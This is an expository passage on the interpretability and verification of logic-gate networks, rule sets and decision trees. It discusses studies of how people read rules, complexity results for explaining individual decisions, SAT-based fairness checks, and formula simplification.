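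Tables were the format people used best, but they are among the first to become impractical as models grow, because a full table of yes/no inputs doubles in length with each new input.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured what different kinds of complexity cost the reader. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences of imaginary aliens, and parallel sets about the aliens' medicines, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants answered three kinds of question:

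- **Simulation:** what would the system recommend for this alien?
- **Verification:** does this recommendation agree with the rules?
- **Counterfactual:** would the answer change if one fact about the alien were different?

There were three experiments in each of the two settings, with 150 recruits apiece. Of the 900 people, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. One experiment varied the length of the rule set from two to ten lines. Another introduced one, three or five intermediate concepts, each a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules. The third varied how often the same condition recurred. The table gives the estimated change in answer time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly:

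| Change | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Intermediate concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and had screened out those who failed the practice questions. Participants did make more errors on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions.

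A concept that has its own definition and appears in several rules is like a hidden neuron. People were faster when the concept was written out in full in each rule, even though this made the lines longer. This counts against the idea that splitting a formula into small named parts always helps. But each concept appeared in only two places, and a network's advantage should be greatest when many later neurons use the same result. Lage and colleagues also suspect that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, which better highlighting might fix.

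Nobody in the experiment had to handle more than ten lines or five concepts. If each gate took six seconds, as one of these concepts did, answering a single question about a network of 130,000 gates would take about 217 hours. The real time could be shorter, since a gate is simpler than most of these concepts, or much longer, since people would have to keep track of thousands of results at once.

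Size isn't a complete measure of difficulty either. Piltaver and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found a few long clauses harder to understand than many short ones of the same total length, and had more trouble understanding models that contradicted what they already knew. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) questions the general assumption that simpler rule models are more interpretable.

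### Finding the reason for one decision

Someone who has been refused may need to know only which facts decided the matter, not the whole formula. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that rejects a submission because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If those two facts guarantee rejection whatever else is true of the submission, they are a sufficient reason. The smallest sufficient reason is usually the most informative.

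Barceló and colleagues asked how hard it is for a computer to answer questions of this kind. In the table, "quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model:

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Threshold neuron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could at most k changes reverse the answer? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Are these facts a sufficient reason? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
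| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these facts fixed, how many cases get a 1? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Computer scientists believe that no problem marked "complete" has an efficient general algorithm. Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than NP, and a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

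The smallest sufficient reason for a threshold neuron's answer is easy to find because the inputs can be ranked by how strongly they support that answer. A program fixes them in that order until the remaining inputs can't change the answer. In the festival example, with good weather, a willing partner and no transport, good weather contributes 6. This exceeds the threshold of 5, and the other inputs can't lower the total, so good weather alone is the smallest sufficient reason.

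In a decision tree, the path to an answer is always a sufficient reason for it, but the path may be longer than necessary. Suppose a tree checks first for the weekend and then for rain, and the answer on rainy days is "take a coat" in both branches. The path for a rainy Saturday contains two facts, although rain alone is enough. When a tree has many branches, finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees the answer can require an impractical search, though checking whether a proposed set guarantees it is quick.

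In a network, even checking that some of the inputs are enough to determine the answer is hard, because a program has to rule out every combination of the remaining inputs that might reverse it. Barceló and colleagues show that ReLU networks can imitate circuits made of AND, OR and NOT, and use such circuits to prove that networks are hard to explain. The hard cases can therefore occur even in networks where every neuron performs a named operation.

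The 0/1 weights do make it easier to count the cases in which a single neuron outputs 1. This is hard for arbitrary weights but quick when the weights are small whole numbers. For a network of such neurons, counting remains hard. Depth may also add difficulty. Under an unproven but standard kind of assumption, Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest input change that reverses an answer is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

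Rule sets and decision lists are also harder to explain than they look. An empty set of facts is a sufficient reason for a model's answer exactly when the model gives every input the same answer. This is easy to check in a decision tree by looking at the leaves. It is harder in a rule set, because several clauses can together cover every case even though none does so alone, as in (x AND y) OR NOT x OR NOT y. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) build many of their proofs on this connection in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, and find that certain explanations are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees.

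These are worst-case results, and explanation can be much easier in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) proved in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that explaining decision lists is hard in general. But they also found that SAT solvers could explain lists used in practical settings very efficiently, and could usually find every explanation of a decision.

Computational difficulty also doesn't match human difficulty. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is computationally easier for a threshold neuron than for a decision tree, yet few people would rather read a hundred weights than a small tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they note that the ranking of models depends on which questions one asks.

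### What a solver can still check

An exact formula remains useful when nobody can read it, because a program can test it for particular faults. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, checked two properties of logic-gate networks:

- **Global fairness:** two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, get the same prediction.
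- **Global robustness:** two people whose numerical features differ only slightly, and whose other features are identical, get the same prediction.

"Global" means the property must hold for every possible pair of people, not just those in the dataset. Both properties apply only when the network's confidence in the first prediction exceeds a chosen level. Confidence is the winning class's share of all the votes, so if one class gets 60 votes and the other gets 20, the confidence is 75%.

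To look for a counterexample, the method encodes two copies of the network as one logical formula, with the conditions that the two people are similar enough, that the first prediction is confident enough, and that the predictions differ. A SAT solver then searches for inputs that satisfy the whole formula. If there are none, the property holds for all inputs.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates, so the largest had 900 gates. The five datasets covered credit, law school, reoffending and two versions of an income task. For each network, the solver had up to eight hours to find the lowest confidence level at which fairness was guaranteed. It succeeded for gender and ethnicity on every dataset except German Credit, where it ran out of time on nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. For one of the largest reoffending networks, each individual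 check took less than ten seconds.

The last layer affected the running time most. On the income data, adding gates to the earlier layers slowed the solver only a little, while adding outputs slowed it substantially. The votes that make these networks hard for people to read also seem to slow the solver, because it has to encode the counting as extra logic.

It is less clear how much easier logic gates are to verify than ordinary neurons. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that exact verification of ordinary networks is often still infeasible for difficult properties. Kresse and colleagues also cite earlier attempts to prove fairness for ordinary networks of similar accuracy, all of which found counterexamples or ran out of time. But that work required fairness at every confidence level, a stricter condition that the networks may not have met.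 Another group reported checking most of its ordinary networks in under a minute, although Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce those times.

A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to specify. Proving that changing an applicant's gender never changes a confident prediction doesn't show that the network ignores other features that correlate with gender. For images, people can easily specify that small changes to the pixels should not matter, but nobody can write a formula for "this is a 3" to compare the network with. Unlike a solver, a person reading four rules about kidney disease can notice a bad one without looking for it.

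### How far a program can shorten the formula

Much of a trained circuit is often redundant, so an obvious remedy is to simplify it automatically. Yue and Jha do this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, after training their logic-gate networks. The checkerboard example shows how much such simplification can achieve. On image classifiers, it typically removes about half the gates.

Copies, constants and disconnected gates are easy to remove, but finding the shortest equivalent formula is hard. For formulas in disjunctive normal form, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as is finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's output. Programs that simplify large circuits therefore use methods that may miss a much shorter version.

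Even a perfect simplifier needs a measure of length. If it minimises the number of clauses, the shortest result it can produce for the Game of Life is the list of 84 clauses. It will find the version with three neurons only if counting is among its operations. A simplifier also preserves the output for impossible inputs unless someone rules them out. Wright's t-shirt rule shrinks from seven clauses to three single conditions only when the program is given the constraint that exactly one temperature feature is true.

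Some functions have no short form in a given set of operations, however much they are simplified. Parity, for example, has no short DNF.

### Many formulas for the same data

A short formula may still be only one of many that fit the data equally well. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, and a dataset of 400 people covers at most 400 of them. A function could give either answer for each of the other 624 or more, so at least 2⁶²⁴ functions agree on everyone in the dataset. Most of these functions have no short formula, but usually more than one does.

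Wright's four printed examples are enough to show this. Both of these rules for wearing a coat fit all four:

- very cold OR (very warm AND outside)
- very cold OR (outside AND NOT warm)

The two functions are equally long, but only the second recommends a coat on a cold day outdoors. The data don't show which function is right, and a reader can tell only because the inputs have names.

Networks with similar accuracy can differ much more in complexity and robustness. Shi, Shih and colleagues trained two networks of the same design to tell 1s from 2s, changing only the random starting point. Reversing the first network's answer on a test image took an average of 4.47 pixel changes, compared with 2.61 for the second. The exact diagram of the first had 1,298 nodes and that of the second had 203, so the simpler function was also more fragile. This is a single pair with slightly unequal accuracies,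 but it is a reason not to choose the shorter formula automatically.

Rudin argues that if many different functions fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. But having many accurate functions also means that the formula found by training doesn't show which inputs matter in the world. It shows exactly which inputs the network uses, and another equally accurate network might use different ones.

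Exact formulas make such disagreements easy to find, because a SAT solver can search for an input on which two formulas differ. For the two coat rules, if we add the constraint that exactly one temperature feature is true, the only case the solver can return is cold and outside. A person can then decide which rule gives the right answer.
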